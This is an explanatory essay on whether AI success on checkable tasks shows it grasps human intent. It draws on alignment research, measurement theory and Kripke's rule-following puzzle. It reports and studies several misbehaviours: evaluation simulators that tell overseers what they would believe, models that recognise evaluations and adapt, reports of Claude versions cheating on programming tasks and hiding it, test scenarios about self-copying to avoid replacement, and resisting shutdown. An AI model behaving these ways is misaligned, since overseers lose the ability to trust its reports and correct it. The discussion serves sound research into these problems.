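# Does Success on Checkable Tasks Show That an AI Understands What People Mean?

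## The question and the terms it needs

Developers judge an AI model mainly by its results on tasks whose answers they can check, such as exam questions, mathematical proofs and programs that must pass tests. People then use the same model for work they cannot check well, such as long research projects or advice on matters where experts disagree. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how much good results on checkable work show about how the model does on other work. The dispute is partly statistical, because it concerns what a sample of tested cases shows about untested ones, and partly philosophical, because people disagree about what it would take for a model to understand a request.

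*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that illustrates most of the difficulty. Developers train a model to label pieces of computer code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer labels the training snippets and makes no mistakes on them. Later the developers give the model code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

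The model could fit the training labels perfectly either by reporting whether the code is correct or by predicting what the engineer would say about it. Both policies gave the same answers throughout training because the engineer was right about every training snippet. On the subtle code, the first policy answers "incorrect" and the second answers "correct". Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence fits several hypotheses that disagree about new cases.

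Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for a model that gives the answer its evaluator would believe. Paul Christiano, who posed the general problem with two co-authors in 2021, called it the human simulator, but the evaluator could also be a test suite or another AI model with its own blind spots. Developers hope instead for a direct translator, which puts what it takes to be true into human terms. Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, which is giving the true answer, from honesty, which is giving one's own best guess. A direct translator is sure to be honest, but it can still be wrong. A simulator doesn't need a plan to deceive, because it is following a rule that earned full marks. Friedl and colleagues prove theorems about whether any training method could rule out evaluation simulators.

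### Checkable tasks and fuzzy tasks

A task is checkable if people, or a program they trust, can reliably judge its result right or wrong. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, contrasts fuzzy tasks with "crisp" ones, where experts reliably agree on the right answer. Proving a theorem is crisp, while deciding what a research paper's results imply is fuzzy because reasonable experts may differ.

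Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. Hardly anyone could write down a rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, yet nearly everyone can recognise one. Bowkis and colleagues therefore reserve the phrase "hard to supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Systematic flaws matter because random errors tend to average out over thousands of labels, while errors that all the labellers share remain in the training signal.

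The engineer's subtle code does not fit this scheme well. The task is not fuzzy, because the program either does what its specification requires or doesn't, but this engineer cannot check it with these tools. A task can therefore be uncheckable either because the checker cannot tell whether an answer is correct or because nobody has settled what a good answer would be. A better engineer or a formal proof might solve the first problem, but solving the second requires somebody to decide what they want.

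Checkability also depends on who is checking, and even qualified people miss many errors. In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers assessed papers on clinical trials and noticed 27% of the methodological errors that researchers had planted in them. In 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California ran an extended version of the exercise with 15 language models, and the best of them found 96%, according to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewers, because nobody had asked them to list every error, and many may have stopped at the first one serious enough to reject the paper. Even so, a reviewer's failure to mention a flaw is much weaker evidence than the faultless labels in the code example.

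Tasks can be more or less checkable. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith ranks research roughly by how hard it is to evaluate. The easiest is work where the main question is whether some number went up, followed by ordinary empirical science and then conceptual work.

### Intent and novel settings

Intent is what a person means by an instruction, including what they leave unsaid. An engineer who asks "is this code correct?" wants to know whether the code is correct, not whether they would think so. Engineers don't spell this out because no human colleague would need to be told. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano defined intent alignment as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". A model might try to answer the question the engineer meant and still mislabel a snippet because it lacks skill, and a highly skilled model might be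 trying to do something else.

A novel setting is a situation that differs from those in which developers trained and tested the model. The subtle code is one example. A setting can also be novel because it changes what the model can do, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) illustrate in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. Many safety tests describe a scenario to a language model in a few sentences and ask how it would act. For example, a test might tell the model that its weights will be replaced tomorrow and that it has access to the file system, then ask whether it would copy itself. An agent is a language model with tools that let it act. An agent working in a real company might learn of the replacement from half a sentence in an email, among unrelated messages and with no question attached. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's replies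 to the short description are unlikely to represent what the agent would do.

### What a held-out test guarantees

One inference from tested cases to untested ones is mathematically justified. Developers set aside part of their labelled data, train the model on the rest, and then measure its error rate on the part they set aside. Because the model is fixed before the test, measuring its error only requires estimating an average from a random sample, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. Opinion polls work on the same principle.

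A result called Hoeffding's inequality supplies the margin of error. For a test of m items, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|test error − true error| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2m ),

where the true error is the model's error rate over the whole source from which the test items came. With 10,000 items and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. With 1,000 items it is about 4.3. The bound holds for any model, any training algorithm and any training set, a point that *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) stresses. Nobody has to know how the model works, or whether it understands anything.

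But the guarantee holds only if the test items are fresh. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. If developers instead test model after model on the same items and keep whichever scores best, the winning model will look better than it is, sometimes by a lot.

The test items must also come from the same source as the questions the model will face later. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) calls this the key assumption behind the whole practice. It is hard to verify even in favourable cases. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) describes a second test set for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, built by repeating the process that had produced the original. The researchers could call the new set only a close approximation,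 because the source has no precise definition. The source can also change over time. The introduction to causal inference points out that people who have seen the data may change their behaviour because of it. For example, if a company relied on an automatic code checker, its programmers would probably start writing whatever the checker passes.

Invented numbers show where the guarantee stops applying in the code example. Suppose the direct translator and the evaluation simulator each label 10,000 held-out snippets without an error. With 95% confidence, each model's error rate on further snippets of that sort is below 1.4%. Both are then tested on 500 snippets whose faults the engineer cannot see. A translator skilled enough to find the faults labels all 500 correctly, while the simulator gets all 500 wrong. Neither result violates the bound, because the 500 snippets came from a different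 source. Testing on another 100,000 ordinary snippets would tighten the bound but still not distinguish the two models. If the engineer also supplied the labels for the 500, the simulator would get a perfect score and the translator would get zero.

### Certifying and supporting

Certifying a conclusion means guaranteeing it, at least under stated conditions, while supporting a conclusion means making it more probable. A held-out test certifies a range for the error rate on more questions of the same sort. It can at most support a conclusion about other questions, and how strongly depends on facts about models and tasks that Hoeffding's inequality does not include.

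The support can be considerable. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) trained image classifiers on pictures from one source and tested them on pictures from others. Accuracy was consistently lower on the unfamiliar pictures, but in many cases plotting it against accuracy on the familiar ones gave a precise straight line, so the models kept their ranking. In those cases, the familiar scores were a good guide to which model would do better on the new pictures, although no theorem guaranteed this.

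*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) concerns models that can recognise an evaluation and adapt to it. Its main theorem is that good behaviour on a finite set of tests does not uniquely identify such a model as aligned, because a misaligned model could have behaved in the same way. The tests therefore cannot certify that such a model is aligned, but the theorem does not determine how probable alignment is given the good behaviour. That probability depends on how common such misaligned models are likely to be. Good test results can therefore be evidence of alignment, even strong evidence, without proving it.

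### Representing, being guided, continuing to be guided

The sentence "the model understands what people mean" can express three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that the model represents what people mean, in that something in its internal workings carries that information. The second is that this representation guides the model's behaviour. The third is that it continues to do so in new settings.

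In the code example, a model might have detailed information about the faults in a snippet and about what human engineers tend to overlook. If asked, it might even explain correctly that engineers who ask whether code is correct want to know about the code. These facts concern what the model represents and do not show which piece of information determines the label. The training snippets cannot show this either, because the truth and the engineer's verdict always agree in them.

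Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make a related distinction between capabilities and propensities. A model has a capability if it would usually succeed at something when it tried, and a propensity if it tends to do it. For example, a model may be able to give instructions for a bioweapon but refrain from doing so. Similarly, a correct paraphrase of an instruction is evidence that the model can work out the meaning, but whether the model acts on that meaning depends on its propensities. They also distinguish behavioural assessments, which look at a model's outputs, from internal assessments, which look at the processes that produce them.

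A model that is guided by what people mean in every tested case may not be guided by it elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as competent pursuit, in a new setting, of a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. This differs from ordinary failure, in which the model lacks the skill for the task, as when it finds the subtle code too hard and guesses. If it instead labels that code "correct" because the engineer would, it is competently pursuing the wrong goal. Either failure might not show in the test results until the model is given the subtle code.

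Psychologists face a similar problem with construct validity, the requirement that a test measure what it is meant to measure. A questionnaire about extraversion is of little use unless high scorers also behave like extraverts at parties and at work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young apply this standard to AI. They argue that testing a model's general tendencies relies on the assumption that its behaviour carries over from one real situation to another, and that this assumption needs its own evidence.

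### Why the question presses now

The gap mattered less while people did the uncheckable work themselves. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. TechRadar adds that even when work looks finished, it can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. The success rates OpenAI published in September counted only tasks for which it could find a ground-truth outcome, so they describe the checkable part of the work.

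The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 notes that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The institute's leaders warned the British prime minister the same month that this may not last. According to Inc. Russia's report on their letter, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, and any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. AI safety research faces a further obstacle, according to Bowkis and colleagues, because nobody can directly measure whether a skill has carried over to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on that task.

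Researchers and philosophers have answered the question in four main ways. Some hold that broad agreement with people across many varied tasks is good evidence that a model follows their meaning where nobody can check. Others hold that no finite set of checks can establish this, since a model could pass all of them and still diverge later. A third group holds that the evidence must come from the processes inside the model that produce its answers. A fourth holds that human intent is partly unknown or unsettled, so on some tasks there is no finished meaning for a model to match. A person can hold more than one of these views, and many who deny that checks could ever certify a model's understanding still think that checks provide a good deal of evidence for it.

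## The case that broad agreement is good evidence of understanding

We judge whether a person understands a word from a sample of the ways they use it. A teacher who has watched a pupil use fractions correctly in a few dozen varied problems concludes that the pupil knows what a fraction is, and expects sensible answers to problems that neither of them has seen. People who take broad agreement as good evidence of understanding apply the same standard to AI models. They argue that if a model has done what people meant across many thousands of varied requests, the best guess is that it will do so on the next one, even where nobody can check.

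### Understanding on a finite record

Two American philosophers, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, gave reasons to think that this way of judging people is more than a convenience.

In his 1973 essay "Radical Interpretation", Davidson imagined someone trying to understand a speaker without a dictionary or any knowledge of the speaker's beliefs. The interpreter can observe only which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. Suppose Kurt assents to "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby and dissents when it is dry. The obvious hypothesis is that the sentence means it is raining. The evidence doesn't prove this, because what people hold true depends both on what their words mean and on what they believe. Kurt might mean something else and be wrong about it. Davidson's answer was the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is right about most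 things and works out the meanings on that basis. The interpreter aims for a finite set of rules, covering words and how they combine, that gives an interpretation of every sentence Kurt could utter. Each new sentence tests the whole set of rules. Davidson held that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meaning is all there is to learn.

The argument depends heavily on the breadth of the agreement. In the code example, the labels alone don't show whether the model's "correct" means that the program works or that the engineer would approve of it. If an interpreter also asked the model to repair programs, predict their output and describe bugs that reviewers tend to miss, each reading would have to fit many more answers. A model that simulated the engineer on all of those questions would still go undetected, but it would need a much more elaborate rule.

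Dennett reached a similar view by thinking about prediction. Someone who wants to predict a chess program's next move can ignore the circuits and code, assume that the program wants to win and knows the position, and ask which move would be best. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance, which is also the title of his 1987 book. He held that if people can reliably predict much of a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires, then it has them. He denied that the stance is a stopgap until somebody finds the real beliefs inside the machine.

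Dennett and Davidson both meant more by behaviour than a list of test results. The pattern Dennett had in mind includes what the system would do in situations that never arise. On this view, someone who knew the whole pattern would have nothing further to find out, but a thousand test answers are only a sample of it. Davidson's support for this case is also limited, because he thought that words get their meaning partly from the speaker's causal contact with the things they are about. He doubted that typed conversation alone could show that a machine meant anything by its answers.

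We can usually predict from a sample of a person's answers how they will answer similar questions. A pupil who can add fractions rarely uses a rule that fails only when the denominator is above 1,000, and teachers know which misunderstandings to look for. But whether models go wrong in the same ways as people is disputed, so the argument needs some independent reason to expect a model's concepts to resemble human ones.

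### Why a model might pick up human concepts

One reason to take broad agreement as evidence of understanding is that language models first learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people using human concepts. A model will better predict what follows "he kept his promise, but only technically" if it tracks the difference between the letter of a promise and its spirit.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a 2025 essay he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith contrasts AI training with evolution. Natural selection could not give early humans the direct aim of spreading their genes, because nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until recently. But models probably acquire concepts like honesty and helpfulness early, before developers start rewarding honest and helpful answers. Carlsmith grants that a model can have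 a concept without being motivated by it, but he thinks having the concept so early makes it more likely to shape what the model does.

In 2021, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a more general reason, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he sets out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He starts with an example from physics. When balls bounce around in a closed box without losing energy, their collisions soon scramble all information about where each ball started, but the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same. Those three quantities are all anyone needs to predict how the box will affect things far away. Similarly, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but predicting how a gearbox will behave requires only the angle through which the gear has turned.

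Wentworth hypothesises that most physical systems have short summaries like these, that the summaries are the concepts people use every day, and that very different kinds of learner will find roughly the same ones. If he is right, a neural network and a human child would both arrive at "tree" because the world makes that concept useful. He presented this as an empirical claim that nobody yet had the tools to test. He hoped to build a tool that would measure the abstractions in real systems, so that researchers could check whether they matched concepts people recognise. Two years later, in *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out formal proofs of several of the theoretical results but also criticised the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

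The hypothesis looks most plausible for things like trees, gears and the energy of a gas. It is less clear that every capable learner would need to track what an engineer meant by "is this code correct?" But language models may learn human concepts even if the general hypothesis is false, because they learn from text in which people have already sorted the world into those concepts. For the same reason, finding human-like concepts in a language model is good evidence about language models but weak evidence for Wentworth's claim about all learners. The reassurance is weakest where people have not yet formed the concepts themselves, which could include some of the research they would most like to hand over to AI.

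Matthew Barnett made the best-known argument of this kind about an actual model. His *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) examined some older worries about AI in light of GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had written about a person who wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building and gets a result that satisfies only the words, such as her being thrown out of it. His colleague Nate Soares had used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps fetching water until the room floods. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, unlike the broom, generally did what he intended when this differed from what he had literally asked, and that it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions.

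Barnett argued that anyone could now get something close to an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, by describing an outcome to GPT-4 and asking how good it was. MIRI's researchers called the problem of producing such a function the value identification problem. He thought GPT-4's answers were approaching the reliability of an average person's, and he argued that this was the right standard because Yudkowsky's essay said the missing information was in the wisher's ordinary judgements. Barnett's claim was more specific than that GPT-4 understands human values, since a model could understand them perfectly and still lie about them or keep quiet. He said explicitly that he was not claiming that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

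This evidence comes from requests where ordinary people can recognise a good answer. It strongly supports the claim that GPT-4 represented much of what people mean. The model also carried out instructions sensibly, which gives some support to the claim that this information guided its behaviour on everyday tasks. The evidence doesn't show how the model behaves on subtle code.

### What robust competence requires

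Good answers to familiar questions could come from correlations in the training data that hold only while the world stays the same. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent relying on such correlations cannot do well when its environment changes in enough different ways.

A causal model describes which things tend to occur together and what would happen if somebody intervened. Barometer readings fall before storms, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain. In Richens and Everitt's version, each variable in the environment has arrows pointing to it from its direct causes, and a probability for each of its values given the values of those causes.

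The agent in the theorem observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a score, which Richens and Everitt call its utility. Its regret, δ, is the difference between the average score of the best possible policy and its own. Something then changes the environment by forcing a variable to a new value, shifting it or adding noise to it. The agent learns what kind of change has occurred but gets no chance to retrain. If its regret stays below δ after every such change, an observer can work out an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. For each variable v with direct causes pa, the model's probabilities P′ differ from the true ones P by a limited amount:

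|P′(v | pa) − P(v | pa)| ≤ γ(δ),

where γ(0) = 0 and, for small regret, γ grows in proportion to δ. An optimal agent therefore yields the exact model, while a slightly worse one yields a slightly blurred model in which some weak causal links may be missing.

An agent's decisions can reveal probabilities that it never states. Suppose an agent gets one point for correctly guessing whether a hidden light is on. The light is on with probability p, which an observer doesn't know. The observer tells the agent that somebody will turn the light off with probability q and otherwise leave it alone, so the light will be on with probability (1 − q)p. The agent should guess "on" as long as this is above one half. If it switches from "on" to "off" when q reaches 0.375, then (1 − 0.375)p = 0.5, and the observer can calculate that p = 0.8. Richens and Everitt use many such switching points to recover whole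 networks of causes, including variables that the agent never observes.

Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires understanding, in the sense of having learned a causal model. They illustrate this with a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To keep making good decisions there without experimenting, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. Any medical AI that matched the doctor's adaptability would need similar knowledge.

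The theorem rests on several premises:

- The agent must do well after changes to any of the environment's variables, and after any random mixture of such changes.
- The goal is fixed, and the observer knows what it is.
- The agent's decision does not alter the environment on the way to the score. This fits tasks such as labelling code but not an agent that acts step by step in a company's systems. Richens and Everitt thought they could drop this premise, and a follow-up has the broader title *General agents contain world models* (2025).
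- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and the result holds for "almost all" environments, which leaves out a few finely balanced exceptions.

The calculation depends on knowing the goal. The observer in the light example assumed that a right "on" and a right "off" each earned one point. If a right "on" earned three points and a right "off" earned one, the agent should guess "on" whenever the probability was above one quarter, and the same switch at 0.375 would mean that p was 0.4. The observer could discover the scoring in such a simple case by trying other changes, but Richens and Everitt take the scoring as given.

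The theorem supports the view that broad agreement is good evidence by ruling out one sceptical explanation, that an agent could succeed under all these changes using only surface correlations. But the first premise already includes the situations that people cannot check. In the code example, one change could insert a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. To apply the theorem, developers would have to know that the model still labels such code well, which is what they were trying to find out. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that cope with fewer changes must still have learned a causal model, though a less complete one.

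The theorem also doesn't establish what goal the knowledge is used for. An evaluation simulator that matched the engineer's verdicts under every change would need an excellent causal model of engineers, including what they overlook. It would understand a great deal about code and people, but would still call the subtly flawed code correct because the engineer would.

### From easy questions to hard ones

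The theorem concerns ideal agents, so it can't show how well real models generalize from questions people can label to questions people find harder. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) measured this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, using models that were current in 2023, mainly Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

They tested each model on hard questions under three conditions: after training on easy questions with correct answers, after training on hard questions with correct answers, and with no training examples. Their main measure was the share of the benefit of hard training that easy training also provided:

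supervision gap recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised),

where each term is accuracy on the hard questions. With invented figures, a model that gets 40% right without examples, 50% after hard training and 48% after easy training has recovered 80% of the gap. It still gets more than half the questions wrong, so the measure compares kinds of training and does not show how well the model does overall.

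The questions came from four public collections: school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general knowledge that required combining several facts, and arithmetic word problems. Since "hard" can mean several things, Hase and colleagues measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. The "training" was light. Some runs only put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, and others used 160 to fit a simple classifier to the model's internal activity or to make small adjustments to the model itself.

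When the prompt included examples, easy ones recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on all six human measures of difficulty. High-school examples worked about as well as college examples for college questions. Adjusting the model gave similar results, except that carry-over from easy to hard questions looked weaker on the word problems. Hase and colleagues also deliberately mislabelled some of the examples, at twice the rate for hard questions as for easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels were wrong, training on easy examples gave better results than training on hard ones.

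Performance did fall when the examples were much easier than the questions. On college questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

Ten questions for eight-year-olds can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, perhaps by making it more likely to give answers that it represents as true. They found that trivially simple prompts in the same format did not have the same effect, so the examples must do more than show the model how to format its answers.

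The third-grade examples improved the model's answers to college questions, even though they also fit the rule "answer as an eight-year-old would", which would do very badly on college physics. This counts against the model being a simulator that answers as the people who could have written its examples would. We would expect this kind of result if models tend to generalize from correct answers to what is true.

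But the experiment could not test the engineer's problem directly. Hase and colleagues needed reliable answers to score the models on hard questions, so they used only questions that people had already answered. A model that reported what experts believe would have scored as well as one that reported the truth. They warn that their results may not extend to problems that people cannot answer reliably with any amount of effort, such as unsolved scientific questions. They also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions during their original training. Researchers have since put easy-to-hard methods through tougher tests. Hase and colleagues concluded that scalable oversight, the problem of supervising work too hard for people to judge unaided, may be easier than many had thought. The alignment researcher Jan Leike is similarly optimistic.

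### How much carry-over is enough

A defender of this position does not have to show that a model's concepts match human ones in every conceivable case. Carlsmith argues for a more modest requirement for safety. He calls a situation a dangerous input if it gives a model a real opportunity to go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or taking power from people. If a model follows instructions on all other inputs, and isn't faking this good behaviour, Carlsmith requires only that it also follow instructions on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, or at least that it do nothing catastrophic when it doesn't.

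Carlsmith suggests that picking the options that fit a common-sense reading of some instructions may be similar to picking the pictures that contain cats. Image classifiers make mistakes on specially altered pictures that would not fool a person, so they evidently don't recognise cats in quite the way people do. They are still reliable enough for ordinary use, including on many photographs unlike those in their training data. Similarly, a model might be guided by a slightly different concept from honesty, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in certain other cases. Whether that matters depends on what those cases are and whether the model will ever meet them.

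The comparison is weakest for a model that pursues ambitious goals. Carlsmith describes a problem that alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. An AI instructed to make money and not to lie has a reason to look for profitable actions that fall just outside its concept of lying. Small flaws in the concept then matter much more, because the AI's planning leads it towards them. A cat classifier just labels the pictures it receives and doesn't search for ones it would mislabel.

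Developers also can't test a model on a truly dangerous input, so it has to behave well the first time. In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith notes that people are sometimes justifiably confident about how someone would act in a situation they have never faced. He is quite sure that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance. Such confidence is harder to justify with an AI, because people may be unable to judge its behaviour even on safe tasks, may not understand its internal processes, and may be misled by it deliberately. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have strange motivations, though he thinks it might work.

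The modest requirement is also easier to meet because it takes less than understanding. An evaluation simulator that labels subtly faulty code "correct" has not resisted shutdown or seized power, so it could satisfy Carlsmith's condition without giving the engineer the information they wanted. His argument gives some reason to hope that models will be safe enough to work with, but that is not enough for people who want to rely on a model's answers.

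### Knowing what people want and acting on it

The best-known objection to all this, from Yudkowsky and Soares, is that a system can know what people want without being moved by it. In *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that Anthropic's Claude models would say cheating is wrong if asked in the abstract. Users nevertheless reported that some versions cheated on programming tasks and tried to hide it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare language models to an actress who has studied many drunks in a bar and can imitate any of them on request. Her performance shows how well she knows drunks, even though she is sober. MIRI's researchers used humans as another example in 2017. People now understand that natural selection favoured sexual pleasure because it led to reproduction, but they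 still use contraceptives.

When Barnett's post appeared, Yudkowsky gave the same answer in the comments. He said he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of, and that the hard part was getting the right aims into its preferences. Another commenter said a programmer could just as easily write an AI that phones a random person to ask what is good, and nobody would think that solved much of the problem. Barnett's supporters replied that a language model is more like an adviser built into the AI, who sees everything it sees and thinks as fast as it does.

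The objection is strong against any argument that infers a model's motives directly from its knowledge. It is weaker when applied to a particular model, because it needs evidence that the model's motives differ from what it knows people want. One commenter asked how anybody knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and did not have them, and what observation would tell the difference. GPT-4 did, after all, carry out people's requests as well as describe helpful behaviour. Barnett later acknowledged that its apparent ethics could conceivably be fake, but he found it more plausible that its good behaviour generalised well. Vojta Kovarik, who sides with MIRI on what the problem is, thought that current models do care about people's preferences. He was unsure whether powerful ones would care robustly. They might also care about other things or extend human preferences wrongly to new cases,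 and their concern for those preferences might not last when they pursued goals much harder. If he is right, knowledge of people's wishes already guides today's models, and the dispute is mostly about whether it will guide their successors.

Carlsmith complains that pessimists often treat a model's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard without treating good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. This is fair, because both are evidence about how hard alignment is. But they don't count equally for every claim. For example, a few instances of deliberate cheating are enough to refute the claim that Claude is always honest, while thousands of honest answers can only make it more probable.

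Yudkowsky and Soares accept that models represent much of what people want, although they doubt that a model's concept of goodness is accurate enough for a superintelligence to pursue. They also accept that behaviour is good evidence of ability. An actor who does two hundred push-ups on stage is strong, whatever character he is playing. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they discuss a 2025 experiment in which models that learned to write flawed code also began to behave badly in unrelated ways, such as declaring themselves Nazis. They consider this slightly good news, because it suggests that training a model to behave well in one respect might improve its behaviour in others. They expect relatively weak AIs to be more useful as a result, and they firmly predict failure only for superintelligence. For a model that checks code today, their argument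 is a reason not to treat knowledge of what the engineer wants as proof that the model will act on it, but it does not show how often the model will fail to do so.

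## The case that no finite set of checks settles what a model has learned

Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a powerful model will know what people want and pursue something else. Underdetermination is a more general problem, in which the same answers fit more than one rule. It arises even for a model that nobody suspects of having its own aims. Philosophers were arguing about it decades before language models existed, and their main example was adding two numbers, one of the easiest tasks to check.

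### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke developed a puzzle from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. (Everyone has some such limit, and 57 just keeps the arithmetic easy.) They now work out 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic tells them that the answer should be 5, because in the past they used "plus" to mean a different function, quus:

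x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum they have ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. The sceptic argues that if they want to go on using the word "plus" as they did before, they should answer 5.

Kripke thought the suggestion was crazy, but he wanted to know which fact makes it false. The person might reply that they learned a general method: count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. But they have only counted heaps up to a certain size, so the sceptic can ask whether by "count" they meant counting, or some procedure that gives 5 whenever one of the original heaps was large. The sceptic can ask the same question about any further instruction they cite, because they have applied its words only a finite number of times too.

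The sceptic grants the person a perfect memory and full access to their past behaviour and their mind. Philosophers therefore usually take the puzzle to be about whether any fact settles what the person meant, rather than whether anyone could discover that fact. Hannah Ginsborg and others disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022).

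Developers have a less profound problem than Kripke's. A trained model is a program, so there is a fact about how it would respond to any question they could give it, and they can ask whether it will label subtly faulty code "correct" without a theory of meaning. But they have seen only some of its answers, and many rules fit those answers. The replies to Kripke are useful to them if they show how a finite set of answers could support one rule over the others.

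### What could rule out quus

One reply appeals to dispositions, meaning what a person would do if the occasion arose. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, the person would have answered 125 if anyone had asked for 68 + 57 last year, and on this view that disposition made them an adder.

The sceptic can respond by moving the point at which quus departs from plus to numbers so long that nobody could live long enough to read them, and so nobody has a disposition to add them. The philosopher Simon Blackburn answered that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it could never get there intact. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would break without any change to its nature, whereas a person would need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. A person with a brain like that could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody concludes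 from this that they have the potential to be world champion.

A more practical difficulty is that people can be disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If their dispositions determine what they mean, they mean some other function and have answered correctly, yet we want to say that they mean addition and got it wrong. Jared Warren has proposed counting only the answers people give in normal conditions, when they are sober and alert. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a clear-headed person who gives a particular set of answers might still mean addition and be right, or mean something else and be wrong.

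For developers, the problem of mistakes matters more than the problem of enormous numbers. When the model in the code example calls a faulty program "correct", it may lack the skill to find the fault, or it may be predicting what the engineer would say. Its answers on subtle code can't distinguish these explanations unless someone can tell which answers are mistakes.

The American philosopher David Lewis gave a different reply in 1983. He held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that have them really resemble one another. Cases of adding are all alike, while quus combines two different procedures, which makes it "worse by a disjunction", as Lewis put it. On his view, a person means the most natural of the meanings that fit their use of a word.

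Boghossian objected that he could see no single notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties, like the charge of an electron, and mathematical functions. Another objection is that people know what they mean without comparing hypotheses about their own past behaviour. That objection has little force against developers, who study the model from outside and have to compare hypotheses anyway. To use Lewis's idea, they would need a way to rank the rules that fit the record and a reason to think that training tends to produce the highly ranked ones.

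They probably have enough of both to dismiss rules like quus. Hardly anyone expects a code checker to approve every program whose length is a multiple of 9,973. But "say what the engineer would say" is a single policy that applies to every program without arbitrary exceptions, and it is not obviously less natural than "say whether the code is correct".

Kripke answered, on Wittgenstein's behalf, by giving up the search for a fact about the individual and turning to the community. People say that Jones means addition by "plus" if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on simple sums, and if his mistakes aren't bizarre. Such judgments are useful because they help people know which grocers they can rely on to count out five apples. Boghossian replied that if there are no facts about which rules people follow, there are none about whether the community follows its own rule for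 describing Jones.

Others accept that there are facts about what a person means, and hold that a person can follow a rule because other people have trained them in a practice. Alexander Miller adds that this training almost always works on humans because of general facts about human nature. Children shown a few dozen sums go on to add the same way everyone else does.

To extend this reply to AI, someone would have to show that neural networks also go on as people do, and the success of teaching children is no evidence for that. Agreement with a community is also a poor test in the code example. If every engineer would miss a certain fault, a model that simulates engineers agrees with the whole community about it, and a model that reports the fault is the odd one out. (Where the community has no settled practice at all, there is nothing yet to agree with.)

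None of these replies proves that a finite record fits only one rule. But that alone is no more reason to distrust a model than to distrust a bridge, a medicine or a colleague, since people have only finite records of those too. The problem becomes serious when someone can name a rival rule that training might really produce.

### The guarded diamond

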